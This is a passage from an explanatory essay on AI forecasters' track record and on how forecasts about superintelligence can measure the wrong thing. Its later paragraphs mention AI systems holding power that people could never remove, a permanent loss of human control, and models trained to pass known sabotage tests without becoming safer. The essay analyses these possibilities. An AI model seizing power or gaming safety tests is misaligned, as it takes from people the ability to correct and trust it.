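Ren and Khoja gave a 60% chance that AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. Under their rules, AI must either beat superforecasters who work without AI or get a better Brier score than a respected platform on a representative set of questions. Matching superforecasters doesn't meet the first criterion, but it may well mean outperforming most trained people, so a clairvoyant would have to ask which standard they meant. Under either standard, the result looks bad for Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted, according to Ren and Khoja, that this would take at least a decade.

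Cheap AI forecasts could make it much more practical to test theories about superintelligence on earlier results. Two people who disagree could have an AI system forecast hundreds of early results, keep the ones on which their theories differ most, and update the forecasts every week. But the cup's questions cover only about four months. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over periods of years, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

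AI forecasters are also unproven on conditional questions, and the main forecast in each of the two examples about superintelligence is conditional. The researchers whom Astral Codex Ten interviewed expected this skill to improve gradually, and thought it was still below that of top superforecasters. They doubted that telling an AI forecaster to assume very fast AI progress would help much, because it then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, as people have, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

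Developers can test an AI forecaster on past events by giving it only information from before they happened, which nobody can do with a person. If the model has learned nothing about later events, this could produce a record of long-range forecasts without decades of waiting, but the record would not cover any period in which a superintelligence existed.

### What precise measures can miss

A forecast can have all seven parts and still measure the wrong thing. Ren and Khoja give a 40% chance that by the end of 2040 civilisation on Earth will use over 100 times as much energy as it did in 2025. The clairvoyant could easily say whether this came true. But it would also come true if humanity were extinct and AI systems were running the power plants, so a correct forecast would not show whether superintelligence had benefited humanity.

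The forecast about ageing requires a therapy to reduce the average "biological age" of at least 100 people by ten years, as measured by markers such as chemical changes to DNA. The therapy must also improve at least two functions, such as memory or heart health, by 25%. A drug might reset the markers and improve both functions for a while without lengthening anyone's life. Checking whether people lived longer would be a more convincing test, but it would take decades.

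The doubter of the extinction forecast would be right even if only 10,000 people survived, in bunkers. The doubter would also be right if eight billion people lived comfortably under AI systems that they could never remove from power, although many writers would call that an existential catastrophe. The disease forecast could come true even if only the owners of AI had any say in how everyone else lived.

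Measures can also become unreliable once people try to score well on them. If developers know which sabotage tests will settle a public forecast, they can train their models to pass those tests, and the scores will improve whether or not the models become safer. Secret tests that change every year would help, but outsiders would have to trust the people who set them.

Forecasters can reduce these problems by using several measures for each claim and asking a panel one broad question, such as whether people could still switch off the most powerful AI systems if they decided to. This question would partly fail the clairvoyance test, and panellists might disagree about the answer, but it would still show a permanent loss of control that a head count or disease statistics would not.
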